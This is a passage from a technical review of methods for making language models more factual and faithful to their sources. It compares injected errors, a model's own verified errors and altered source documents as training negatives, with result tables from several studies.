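Other researchers have had less success with these rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with the precision-type reward and the all-or-nothing one. Their score combines precision with the number of correct claims:

| Model | Before training | Precision-type reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
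| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama improved clearly, while the scores of the two smaller Qwen models changed by less than one point. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment, however, Qwen3-8B improved a lot. The two teams used different measures and training prompts, so both results could be right, but the gain evidently depends on the setup.

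Luo and colleagues' own method trains the model on edited versions of its answers, without using rejected answers. A verifier labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 removes the unreliable material from the final answer. This raised all four scores, to between 63.2 and 73.1. With a further stage for the smaller models, the Qwen answers became about 60% shorter. Information about a model's own errors can therefore be useful without preference pairs.

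In the most thorough check so far, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods, including those of Lin and colleagues and of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, but could not fully reproduce any of them. Lin and colleagues' method improved the accuracy of biographies, scoring 54.2%, above the published 47.9%. But its answers beat the standard model's on helpfulness in only 37.7% of comparisons, compared with the published 51.2%.

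Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared them on the same four test sets. No method was significantly better than the untrained model, with two exceptions on long answers. Training on fixed preference data and training online performed similarly, and both barely changed the supervised fine-tuned model.

This is strong evidence that the published gains are fragile, but weaker evidence that the methods don't work. The reproduction of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training, and precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. All five methods also trained small add-on matrices instead of the whole model, which may have limited how much the model could change. Neither Tian and colleagues' method nor Gu and colleagues' was among the five.

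## Are injected errors or a model's own errors better negatives?

When a program changes "Flintshire" to "Bettisfield" in the owl summary, researchers know which word is false without paying anyone to check, and the rest of the sentence stays the same. But the summarizer might never make that error itself. If its usual mistake is to write that the RSPCA has already released the owl, training on swapped place names does little to prevent that.

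A model's own errors don't have this problem, but a verifier has to find them, so the labels are only as accurate as the verifier. The chosen and rejected responses also tend to differ in more than their facts. On one dataset in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a study of updating a model's knowledge, the rejected response was longer than the chosen one in at least 98% of pairs, by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 on average. If both responses come from the same model, they may instead be too similar. Zhao and Li (2025) point out in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* that such responses often share errors. If both say that the owl is free, the model learns nothing about that claim from the pair.

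### How a verifier's mistakes end up in the pairs

Suppose a model summarizes 1,000 short news stories and gets the place wrong in 100 of them. A verifier correctly judges 80% of the true summaries and 80% of the false ones. It flags 80 of the false summaries but also 180 of the 900 true ones, so only 31% of the flagged summaries are false. Of the 740 that pass, 20 are false.

If a program pairs flagged summaries with passing ones, and the mistakes are independent, 100 pairs break down like this:

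| Chosen | Rejected | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | 30 |
| True | True | 67 |
| False | True | 2 |
| False | False | 1 |

Only two pairs are reversed, but in another 67 both the chosen and the rejected summaries are true. These pairs teach the model to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly flags, perhaps unusual place names. The problem gets worse as the model improves, because a smaller share of the flagged summaries contain real errors.

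*Style-Debiased DPO* suggests that training a model to reject correct answers can harm it. The rejected responses came from the model being trained, and many were correct. With Qwen3, 13% were factually wrong, and ordinary DPO lowered the overall score by 0.359 compared with the previous training stage. With Gemma 4, 73% were wrong, and the score fell by 0.011. All three models tested improved with a version of DPO that separately handled pairs differing only in style.

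Verifier errors affect the ranking of long answers somewhat less because each score adds up many judgments. Suppose two answers make 20 claims each, with 14 true in one and 9 in the other, and the verifier misjudges each claim 20% of the time. Among such pairs whose scores differ, the worse answer scores higher in about 9%. If the answers have 14 and 13 true claims instead, that figure is about 39%. Keeping only pairs with a large score difference therefore removes many that the verifier ranked in the wrong order.

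Checking more claims averages out the verifier's mistakes only if those mistakes are independent. They won't be if the verifier makes the same factual errors as the model or tends to accept vague claims. Reversed pairs can matter a lot, as Chaduvula and colleagues found when they corrected them.

### Few direct comparisons

No published experiment appears to compare injected errors with a model's own verified errors as negatives for training it to write long answers, with everything else equal. It is also unclear how much it matters that the errors are the model's own. Gu and colleagues' model improved about three times as much when trained on pairs of its own answers as on pairs written by another model. But *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) reports competitive results from training Qwen on answers by a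 different model, Baichuan.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares the two kinds of error by testing whether reward models, which score answers, can pick the accurate answer out of four. Some of the wrong answers came from models instructed to make subtle factual errors, and others from models answering normally. The test was hardest when all the wrong answers were natural, so the induced errors probably had features that made them easier to detect. Natural errors may also be harder to label correctly, although the researchers discarded the items on which two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, disagreed (about 30%).

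Pandit and colleagues found the opposite when training a detector. Their 3B model learned more from constructed false answers than from a model's own failed answers. But the test benchmarks also contain constructed false answers, which gives training on them an advantage.

For models that write summaries, the closest comparison comes from Duong and colleagues. They compared SCOPE, whose mixed-in tokens make the errors partly the model's own and partly provoked, with Cao and Wang's masked relations, which are injected errors. These are the scores of Llama-2-7B on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness:

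| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked relations | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations (SAMSum) | 80.66 | 81.30 | 83.67 |
| XSum | 56.25 | 57.46 | 65.10 |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 46.89 | 45.64 | 58.17 |

SCOPE did much better than masked relations on XSum and the medical papers, but it used DPO, while the masked relations were used with Cao and Wang's contrastive loss, so either the negatives or the loss could explain the difference. SCOPE's XSum summaries also overlapped much less with the references, with ROUGE-L falling from 34.92 to 27.58. When Cao and Wang used the same loss for both, injected errors and low-confidence summaries scored about equally.

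### Negatives that need no verifier

Duong and colleagues say that collecting the model's own unfaithful outputs would be ideal, but that detecting them automatically is too difficult. Other researchers have also tried to avoid the need for detection by making the model write worse than usual.

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs from a single model's summaries. The chosen summary comes from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, and the rejected one comes from random sampling. Earlier work had found beam search more faithful on average, but nobody checks the individual pairs. The method, MPO, then trains the model on these pairs with DPO.

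The table shows AlignScore for summaries of Reddit posts and XSum articles. Every model started from ordinary fine-tuning. "Chosen only" means further fine-tuning on the beam-search summaries without negatives.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuning | More fine-tuning | Chosen only | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, Reddit | 89.21 | 87.29 | 89.90 | 91.61 |
| Mistral, Reddit | 87.85 | 86.66 | 83.96 | 92.12 |
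| LLaMA2, Reddit | 84.92 | 87.93 | 81.10 | 85.33 |
| GPT-J, XSum | 64.01 | 62.47 | 66.42 | 65.26 |
| Mistral, XSum | 66.31 | 64.99 | 63.74 | 68.58 |
| LLaMA2, XSum | 65.80 | 67.20 | 46.96 | 67.31 |

MPO improved on the starting model every time, though often only slightly, and it had the best score in four of the six rows. Training on the chosen summaries alone usually made the model worse, so the negatives must have helped.

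However, GPT-J's negatives were hardly its own errors, because Choi and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 5, which divides the model's scores by five before it picks a word. A word that was 10,000 times as likely as another becomes only about six times as likely, so a lot of the text must be nonsense. They sampled Mistral's and LLaMA2's negatives at the normal temperature of 1, and Mistral gained the most.

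Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and some specialize in copying from supplied documents. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) provoked errors by switching off the 100 heads most involved in this copying and having the model answer questions from documents. They sorted the resulting errors by hand and found a mix of types similar to that of the model's normal errors.

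They then trained Llama-2 to write faithful answers after one marker and unfaithful answers after another. On five datasets of questions that call for long answers, the 7B model averaged 82.4 for faithfulness, compared with 73.0 for ordinary fine-tuning and 82.3 for GPT-4o. Part of the gain may come from a change at test time, when the method also favours words that are more likely after the faithful marker than after the unfaithful one. Coverage of the reference claims, scored on only one dataset, fell from 47.9% to 42.1%.

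### Correcting errors instead of injecting them

Another option is to start with a model's own faulty summary and correct it. The rejected text then contains a natural error, and the chosen text can stay close to its wording. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) used GPT models both to make good clinical summaries worse and to improve weak ones. When the models made summaries worse, most of the edits that actually caused hallucinations were deletions, although a summary that leaves something out doesn't necessarily contain a false claim.

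Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, correct errors without any outside help. They use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for every step of their method, SCRPO:

1. Write several one-sentence summaries of a document.
2. Split each summary into claims, check them against the document, and calculate the share that it doesn't support.
3. Rewrite each faulty summary with as few changes as possible.
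4. Use the worst original as the rejected response, and the rewritten version of the least faulty one as the chosen response.

The same model then trains on these pairs with DPO and an added cross-entropy term. Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of pair on the same model, with 10,000 documents per dataset. The scores are from MiniCheck, a separate verifier that played no part in making the pairs:

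| Training | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Chat conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.437 |
| MPO | 0.694 | 0.712 | 0.456 |
| SCOPE | 0.713 | 0.721 | 0.440 |
| Original summaries ranked by self-critique | 0.738 | 0.752 | 0.487 |
| Fine-tuning on corrected summaries | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.498 |
| SCRPO | 0.761 | 0.806 | 0.523 |

MPO and SCOPE barely helped here, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because Hu and colleagues left out the fine-tuning on human summaries that both normally begin with. Ranking the original summaries by self-critique worked better, which suggests that checking the samples is worth the effort even when the model itself does the checking.

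Training only on the corrected summaries produced more than half of SCRPO's gain. Adding the rejected summaries as negatives produced the rest, about 0.03 to 0.04.

Hu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, pairing a beam-search summary with its own correction. The two texts should then differ in little besides the errors. This raised the MiniCheck score on XSum to 0.828, compared with 0.761 in the table, and scores were also higher on the other two datasets. But the summaries became less relevant, with GPT-based ratings on XSum falling from 4.23 to 3.97 out of 5. The gain in faithfulness may come from the smaller differences between the texts. It may also come from the tests using beam search too, which made the rejected texts the same kind of output as the summaries being tested.

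Six annotators compared summaries of 80 XSum articles by SCRPO and the original model. They found SCRPO more faithful in 24% of comparisons and less faithful in 1%. The rest, about 75%, were ties, including cases where both summaries had errors.

Self-critique requires a model that can find its own errors. With this method, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 improved, but the 0.5B and 1.5B versions became clearly less faithful. In *TrueBrief*, the 0.5B and 1.5B models from the same family improved when trained with errors that a larger model had injected. The datasets and measures differed, but the contrast makes sense, because a model too weak to judge its own summaries can still learn from injected errors.

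### A detector for clinical summaries

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) use a separate detector to guide a model's corrections of its own summaries. The model summarizes a hospital record as instructions for the patient, and the detector marks content that the record doesn't support. The model revises the summary until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a limit. DPO then uses the first version as the rejected response and the revised version as the chosen one.

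Clinicians who didn't know which model had written which summary counted the hallucinations by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with the MedCat detector | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| DPO on pairs made with MedCat | 7 | 8 | 15 |

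DPO cut the total by about half, and the ratings for relevance and consistency also rose. This result is the best of the variants tried, so it may slightly overstate DPO's benefit.

All of the improvement was in unsupported content. The number of contradictions stayed at eight, although revision with the same detector had reduced it to one. MedCat compares the medical concepts it recognizes in the summary with those in the record, so it is better at detecting added conditions and procedures than misstatements about something the record mentions. The counts are so small that the lack of change in contradictions could also be chance.

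Fine-tuning on the clinicians' own summaries almost doubled the number of hallucinations, presumably because clinicians add things they know from elsewhere. Reference summaries therefore contain unsupported claims outside news too.

The model trained with DPO also produced fewer hallucinations than the revision process that supplied its chosen examples. SCRPO showed the same pattern, scoring 0.761 on XSum, compared with 0.722 for revision at test time. Hu and colleagues think training combines what the model knows from many documents. Another possible reason is that DPO pushes the model away from the rejected texts as well as toward the chosen ones.

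### Mining pairs with an unreliable verifier

In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarize hospital stays from patient records. Their method, VERI-DPO, uses a verifier that labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The verifier's individual judgments are poor. Even when it was fairly confident that the record contradicted a claim, it was right only about 29% of the time, and it found only 18% of the real contradictions. Its flags were still informative, because only about 8% of all claims were contradicted.

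For each prompt, the model writes eight summaries. The score of a summary is

$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5\,n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties},$$

where $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and $n$ is their total. The penalties are for repetition and for text about the task itself. A pair must differ by at least 2 in this score and by no more than six in the number of claims. The chosen summary may have at most two claims labelled as contradicted, and the rejected one needs at least one confident flag.

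This left 1,513 pairs from 2,160 prompts. The verifier labelled an average of 0.5 claims per summary as contradicted in the chosen summaries and 4.8 in the rejected ones. If 29% of these labels were right, the rejected summaries would have about 1.4 real contradictions each and the chosen ones about 0.1. So the chosen summaries can still be more accurate on average than the rejected ones, even though most of the labels are wrong.

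On 20 new patients, VERI-DPO cut the share of contradicted claims from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the verifier used in training, and from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is the better guide because GPT-4o had no part in the training. Two researchers who work on medical text also compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote each one. They preferred VERI-DPO for faithfulness in 56 of 100 judgments and the original model in 18. The trained model's summaries were longer and contained more supported claims, so the improvement didn't come from saying less.

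Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the recipe mattered. They built pairs in four ways from the same prompts and trained three models on each version. The numbers are shares of contradicted claims:

| Pairs | Training verifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| Random pairs in random order | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| No control for claim count or repetition | 1.6% | 8.6% |
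| No limits on flagged claims | 2.0% | 7.1% |

Training on random pairs barely helped, so the verifier's ranking was essential. Without the controls for claim count and repetition, the two responses in each pair differed more in their number of flagged claims, but the trained model repeated itself about five times as much and GPT-4o judged it worse. The limits on flagged claims made no clear difference.

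The gain was much smaller on 1,000 patients from a newer dataset, where GPT-4o found contradictions in 10.2% of claims, down from 11.2%. The share of claims not addressed in the record fell somewhat more, from 7.2% to 4.8%. Both datasets come from the same hospital system, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

### Penalizing only the false words

One of the main advantages of injected errors is that we know which words are wrong. Whole-summary pairs don't show this, but a verifier can mark the false words in a model's own output. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o do this for about 112,000 summaries that four models had written of news and chats. Llama-3.1-8B wrote unfaithful summaries for 17% of the CNN/DailyMail articles, and on average only 8% of the tokens in those summaries were false,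 so a loss that penalized the whole summary would mostly have penalized correct words.

The researchers compared three ways of using the marked words. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss on them, and unlikelihood training uses the $-\log(1-p)$ penalty. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds the first set of weight changes to the original model and subtracts the second. All three improved on training with faithful summaries alone, and unlikelihood training did best.

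Unlikelihood training was also the least sensitive to the weight given to the negatives, and the gradients help explain why. Gradient ascent pushes a token's score down in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push grows as the token becomes less likely. Under unlikelihood training, the push is proportional to $p$, so it shrinks. When a false word's probability has dropped to 0.01, the push is 99 times as strong under gradient ascent as under unlikelihood training.

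This success supports the suspicion that Cao and Wang's poor results with unlikelihood training came from penalizing correct words rather than from the loss itself. Huang and colleagues also argue that injected errors fail to reproduce real ones. But their baseline uses no negatives, so their experiment shows that marked natural errors are useful without testing whether they are better than injected ones.

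### When errors are rare or the answer is known

*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) studies hallucinated translations, which are very rare, so the researchers had to translate huge amounts of text and run a detector over the translations to collect enough examples. Training on the resulting pairs reduced hallucination rates by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages that weren't in the training pairs. The detector has to support the languages involved, and the researchers only tested translation out of English.

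A model's own errors are easy to label on short factual questions, because comparing its answers with the known ones requires almost no verifier. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) takes facts with known answers, has the model generate its most probable answers, and uses the wrong ones as negatives. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure subjects, Qwen3-8B got 16.3% right before training. Ordinary training on the facts raised this to 38.5%, and adding DPO with the negatives raised it to 48.6%. DPO alone lowered accuracy to 13.1%, so on PopQA the negatives helped only when the model was also learning the right answers. On a second dataset, DPO alone did help, but the combination was again best.

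### Choosing between them

A model's own errors are probably better negatives when the model makes them fairly often and a reasonably independent verifier can find them. The verifier can misjudge some claims if each text contains many claims and researchers keep only pairs that differ greatly in score but have similar amounts of content. Researchers have little reason to inject errors when the correct answer is known, as with short facts.

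Injected errors make more sense when the available verifier is weak or the model is too small to judge its own output. Injection also suits serious errors that are too rare to collect, such as a wrong dose in a medical summary, provided someone has confirmed that the original text is right. The injected error should still be one the model could plausibly make.

Corrected summaries combine some advantages of injected errors and the model's own errors, because the error is natural and the rest of the text can stay nearly the same. They would also allow the missing comparison between the two types of negatives. Researchers could use a corrected summary as the chosen response and reject either the model's original version or a copy of the corrected one with an injected error, keeping the loss and number of pairs the same.

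## Can altered documents teach a model to follow its sources?

The negatives described so far are mostly faulty responses to an unaltered source or question. Researchers can also keep a true answer and alter the source so that the two no longer match. They do this mainly for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. RAG lets a model answer questions about private documents and events after its training, but only if the model uses the passages instead of answering from memory.

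Language models often answer from memory even when a passage they are given contradicts it. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice science questions from the FaithEval benchmark in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*. With no passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% correctly. When a passage supported a different answer, it chose that answer only 47.5% of the time.

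If the passage and the model's memory agree, a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Altering the passage separates them.

### Building one pair

A pair about a capital city takes four steps:

1. Start with a true passage, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia, and Parliament has met there since 1927."
2. Replace "Canberra" with another city, say Perth, wherever it occurs. The result is a *counterfactual context*, a source that contradicts what the model remembers.
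3. Ask for the capital of Australia, and use the answer that the altered passage supports, "Perth", as the chosen response.
4. Use the remembered answer, "Canberra", as the rejected response.

DPO works as before, except that the prompt $x$ now contains the altered passage as well as the question.

The rejected answer, "Canberra", is true in the real world and counts as an error only in relation to this passage, while the chosen answer, "Perth", is false. In Chaduvula and colleagues' factuality training, a plain "Canberra" would be the chosen response, so the two kinds of training can conflict. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the prompts differ, and a model could learn to answer "Perth" when it has this passage and "Canberra" when it has none.

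But in every pair of this kind, the rejected response is the answer the model has already memorized. The model could therefore lower its loss by making memorized answers less likely in general, without using the passage. Adding each pair again with the original passage and the labels reversed would remove this shortcut.

### Context-DPO and its benchmark

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models on pairs like this. They also built ConFiQA, a benchmark with 6,000 examples of each of three types of question:

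- **Question answering (QA)** takes one step, and the passage contains one altered fact.
- **Multi-hop reasoning (MR)** takes two to four steps, and one of the facts along the way is altered.
- **Multi-conflicts (MC)** also takes two to four steps, but every fact along the way is altered.

One MC question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The altered text makes Moore an American and Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician, the president of the United States. The chosen response works through both steps to reach Komšić, while the rejected response uses the true facts and answers Charles III. If only Moore's citizenship had changed, as in an MR question, the right answer would be the real US president.

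The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and concern subjects with popular Wikipedia pages, which models are likely to remember. GPT-4 first writes a true description of each subject. A program then replaces the relevant name, including its aliases and grammatical variants. Bi and colleagues chose this order because a model writing the false text directly might ignore or contradict the false fact.

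The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the altered passage, before and after training:

| Model | QA | MR | MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 45.4 → 54.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 30.6 → 54.6 | 21.7 → 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 21.7 → 48.7 | 14.1 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 21.7 → 61.2 | 10.0 → 54.9 |

The paper's headline gains are large, ranging from 35% for Llama2 to 280% for Qwen2. These are relative improvements averaged over the three question types. The 78% figure for Llama3 doesn't match the detailed results, which give about 100%.

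On the harder questions, most of the remaining failures had little to do with memory. After training, Llama2 gave the passage's answer to just 52.7% of the MC questions, but it gave the true answer to only 12.3%. Most of its failures matched neither answer, probably because it failed to connect the reasoning steps.

Bi and colleagues achieved part of the improvement without training, using a prompt that tells the model to use the passage and asks about the opinion expressed in it. The prompt raised Mistral's QA score from 39.3% to 60.3%. On the multi-step questions, Llama2 with the prompt came within about two points of the trained model. But the prompt lowered all three of Llama3's scores.

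Training on the chosen responses alone had little effect. Llama3's QA score rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the other models gained as little. Bi and colleagues conclude that models learn the general habit of following their sources when training compares chosen answers with rejected ones, but not from ordinary fine-tuning. Such a small effect from thousands of examples is surprising, though, and might be due to the training settings. Fine-tuning without negatives did much better in Si and colleagues' later experiments, which used different data.

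Bi and colleagues checked for harm to the models' knowledge with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which supplies no passage. Accuracy changed little, rising from 40.8% to 41.4% for Llama3 and falling most for Mistral, from 54.7% to 52.7%, so the models had evidently not learned to avoid true answers everywhere. They also got better at following instructions to treat some fact as changed. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2's accuracy on such questions rose from 61.0% to 74.4%.

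### Altered documents for summarizers

Song, Park and colleagues (2024) used altered documents with BART and PEGASUS in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*. They replaced one name throughout an article and its reference summary, so the new summary was still faithful to the new article. Wang, Ladhak and colleagues instead used fake documents to produce bad summaries.

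A swap only tests reliance on memory if the model would have expected the original name. Song and colleagues therefore compare two probabilities from the pretrained model: that of the original name given the original article, and that of the new name given the altered article. They keep a swap if the first is higher than the second by at least a set amount. They use the same kind of gap to evaluate the trained summarizers:

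$$M_{CL} = p(e_o \mid D_o, S_o^{<}) - p(e_c \mid D_c, S_c^{<}).$$

Here $D_o$ and $D_c$ are the original and altered articles, $e_o$ and $e_c$ are the first tokens of the original and new names, and $S_o^{<}$ and $S_c^{<}$ are the summaries before those tokens. If a model gives "Turkey" a probability of 0.9 with the original article and the replacement a probability of 0.2 with the altered one, the gap is 0.7. A model that relied only on the article would have a gap near zero.

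Song and colleagues added altered articles equal to about 10% of the training set, and trained with Cao and Wang's contrastive method. They made the same name change in the correct summaries and in the negatives. The gaps on altered test articles were:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Cao and Wang's method | The same, with altered articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, XSum | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.132 |
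| BART, XSum | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.113 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 0.451 | 0.452 | 0.096 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.074 |

Training on Cao and Wang's negatives alone left the gap almost unchanged, so the erroneous summaries had not taught the summarizers to take an unexpected name from the article. Adding altered articles closed most of the gap, and QuestEval scores on the original articles stayed within 0.1 points of those for Cao and Wang's method.

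One altered article, about a Canadian woman arrested for insulting the president, replaces "Turkey" with "Portballintrae", the name of a village in Northern Ireland. The model trained on altered articles wrote that she was arrested in Portballintrae. Four other models, including Cao and Wang's, still wrote that she was arrested or charged in Turkey, or with insulting Turkey's president.

These results don't show that the negatives contributed, because the model also learned from correct summaries of altered articles, and the main comparison has no version trained on those summaries without the negatives. Some of the improvement was also specific to the kind of replacement name used in training. Song and colleagues grouped the names by the probability the pretrained model assigned them, and BART usually did best on the group it had trained on. When it had trained on the least likely names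 from XSum, its gap was 0.081 for names of that kind but 0.285 for the most likely ones.

### Mixing true and altered passages

Si and colleagues' method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. GPT-4o writes passages and questions from Wikidata facts, and the 10,000 training examples are of four types:

| Type of passage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Contains the answer directly | 2,000 |
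| Requires several steps | 2,000 |
| Mixes passages from up to three questions | 1,000 |
| Altered version of any of the above | 5,000 |

The right answer is factually true in half the examples and false in the other half. The model can't get them all right by always giving the memorized answer or always avoiding it, so it has to use the passage.

For each question, the model writes its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences, and a short answer of a few words. The reward is the sum of three parts, each worth 0 or 1. The first checks whether the short answer matches the known one. For the second, the program replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the question again. If the model still gets the short answer right, the long answer must have contained the necessary information. The third is for using the required format. As in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' training, responses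 with below-average rewards serve as the negatives.

The second part is important because when the researchers rewarded only short answers, the model began copying fragments of the passage even when the task called for a long response. GPT-4o rated its long responses 23.5 out of 100, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with the full method.

The altered passages contributed about a quarter of the gain on short answers and more than half of the gain on long responses. In an ablation with Llama-3-8B, Si and colleagues replaced them with the same number of true passages. Average accuracy on short answers was 51.9% before training, 67.8% with only true passages, and 73.1% with the full mixture. The share of long responses in which every statement had support rose from 66.6% to 69.7% with only true passages and to 74.6% with the full mixture.

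### A large dataset with no trained model

*Context-DPO* and CANOE build their altered passages from database facts. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead starts from two existing collections of questions with passages, SQuAD and TriviaQA. A program finds the name or number in the passage that answers the question and replaces it everywhere with another of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers. This worked for 56.7% of the questions and produced 99,094 examples. It failed most often because the answer was not a name or number.

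The paper contains no evidence that the dataset improves a model, because Ju and colleagues left all training and testing to later work. An AI agent did the research and wrote the draft, while people supervised and corrected it.

The quality of the altered passages is also uncertain. The team reports a perfect result for 200 examples, all from SQuAD, but it comes from automatic checks. These confirmed that the new name was present, the old one was gone and the length was reasonable. They did not test whether the passage made sense or supported the new answer. In one altered passage, the singer David Soul comes from "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox become the Amritsar White Sox. In another of the paper's three examples, the intended answer is Sri Lanka, but the passage still names the Maldives. That may be a misprint, but the checks should have caught this kind of error.

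### Rewarding use of the passage directly

Two other methods encourage models to use their sources without any altered passages.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, teach the model to quote the passage while it reasons. Their method, CARE, first fine-tunes the model on 7,739 examples in which the reasoning contains supporting sentences between special markers, then applies reinforcement learning. The reward weights a correct answer at 0.7, quotations at 0.2 and format at 0.1. The quotation part requires only that all text between the markers occurs in the passage, so an accurate but irrelevant quotation also qualifies.

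On CofCA, a set of questions about altered Wikipedia text, CARE raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 from 48.1 to 61.8 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 58.4 to 64.6. In an ablation, training Qwen without the quotation reward greatly improved its results on ordinary multi-step questions but slightly lowered its CofCA score, to 57.3. Adding the quotation reward raised the score to 60.6, and adding a second, harder training set raised it to 64.6. Models can therefore become more faithful to altered passages without training on any.

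Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, instead reward an answer for being more likely with the supporting document than without it. For an answer $y$ to question $q$ with documents $D$, they compute

$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log p(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log p(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\}),$$

where $D^+$ is the set of documents that people have marked as supporting the true answer. The second term uses the document whose removal hurts the answer most. The reward is $\mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, or zero if $\mathcal{E}(y)$ is below a threshold. The division discourages padding. Without it, the model soon wrote repetitive answers up to the maximum length.

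Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 with the document and 0.02 without it. Then $\mathcal{E}$ is 3.7. If the model already remembers the answer, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.75, and $\mathcal{E}$ is only 0.18. The reward favours answers that the model would be unlikely to give from memory. Because the reward doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, Tan and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies it by 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

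PRGB is a test that uses placeholders to prevent models from answering from memory. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B scored 84.7% after fine-tuning, 86.7% with a reward for correctness alone, 88.1% with the document reward and 89.4% with both rewards. In Tan and colleagues' results, the document reward's lead over the correctness reward on PRGB ranged from 0 to 3.6 points across two models and two modes, although they describe its advantage as more than three points in every comparison.

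### Ordinary passages, long passages and several sources

Most of the gains from *Context-DPO* came on questions built in the same way as its training pairs. Si and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with several methods and tested it more widely. "Fine-tuning" here means ordinary training on CANOE's 10,000 examples, without negatives. The first four rows give the percentage of responses that contained the right answer, and the last two give the percentage in which the source supported every statement:

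| Test | Untrained | Fine-tuning | *Context-DPO* | CANOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, altered passages | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| The same questions, true passages | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 84.9 |
| FaithEval, altered passages | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| FollowRAG, retrieved passages | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| XSum summaries | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 |
| Long answers from one passage | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 64.9 |

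*Context-DPO* helped on ConFiQA's altered passages but made almost no difference when the same questions came with true passages. So it didn't teach the model to avoid true answers, but it didn't improve the model's reading in general either. On FaithEval, which pairs altered passages with multiple-choice questions, the model followed the passage less often after training than before. Si and colleagues saw a similar drop on FaithEval with Qwen2.5-7B, from 56.1% to 45.7%.

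CANOE improved every score, which suggests that training on a varied mixture of tasks teaches a model to follow its sources more generally. The scores on summaries and long answers are better evidence of this than the ConFiQA rows, because CANOE's training data contained nothing like those two tasks but used the same 41 types of fact as ConFiQA.

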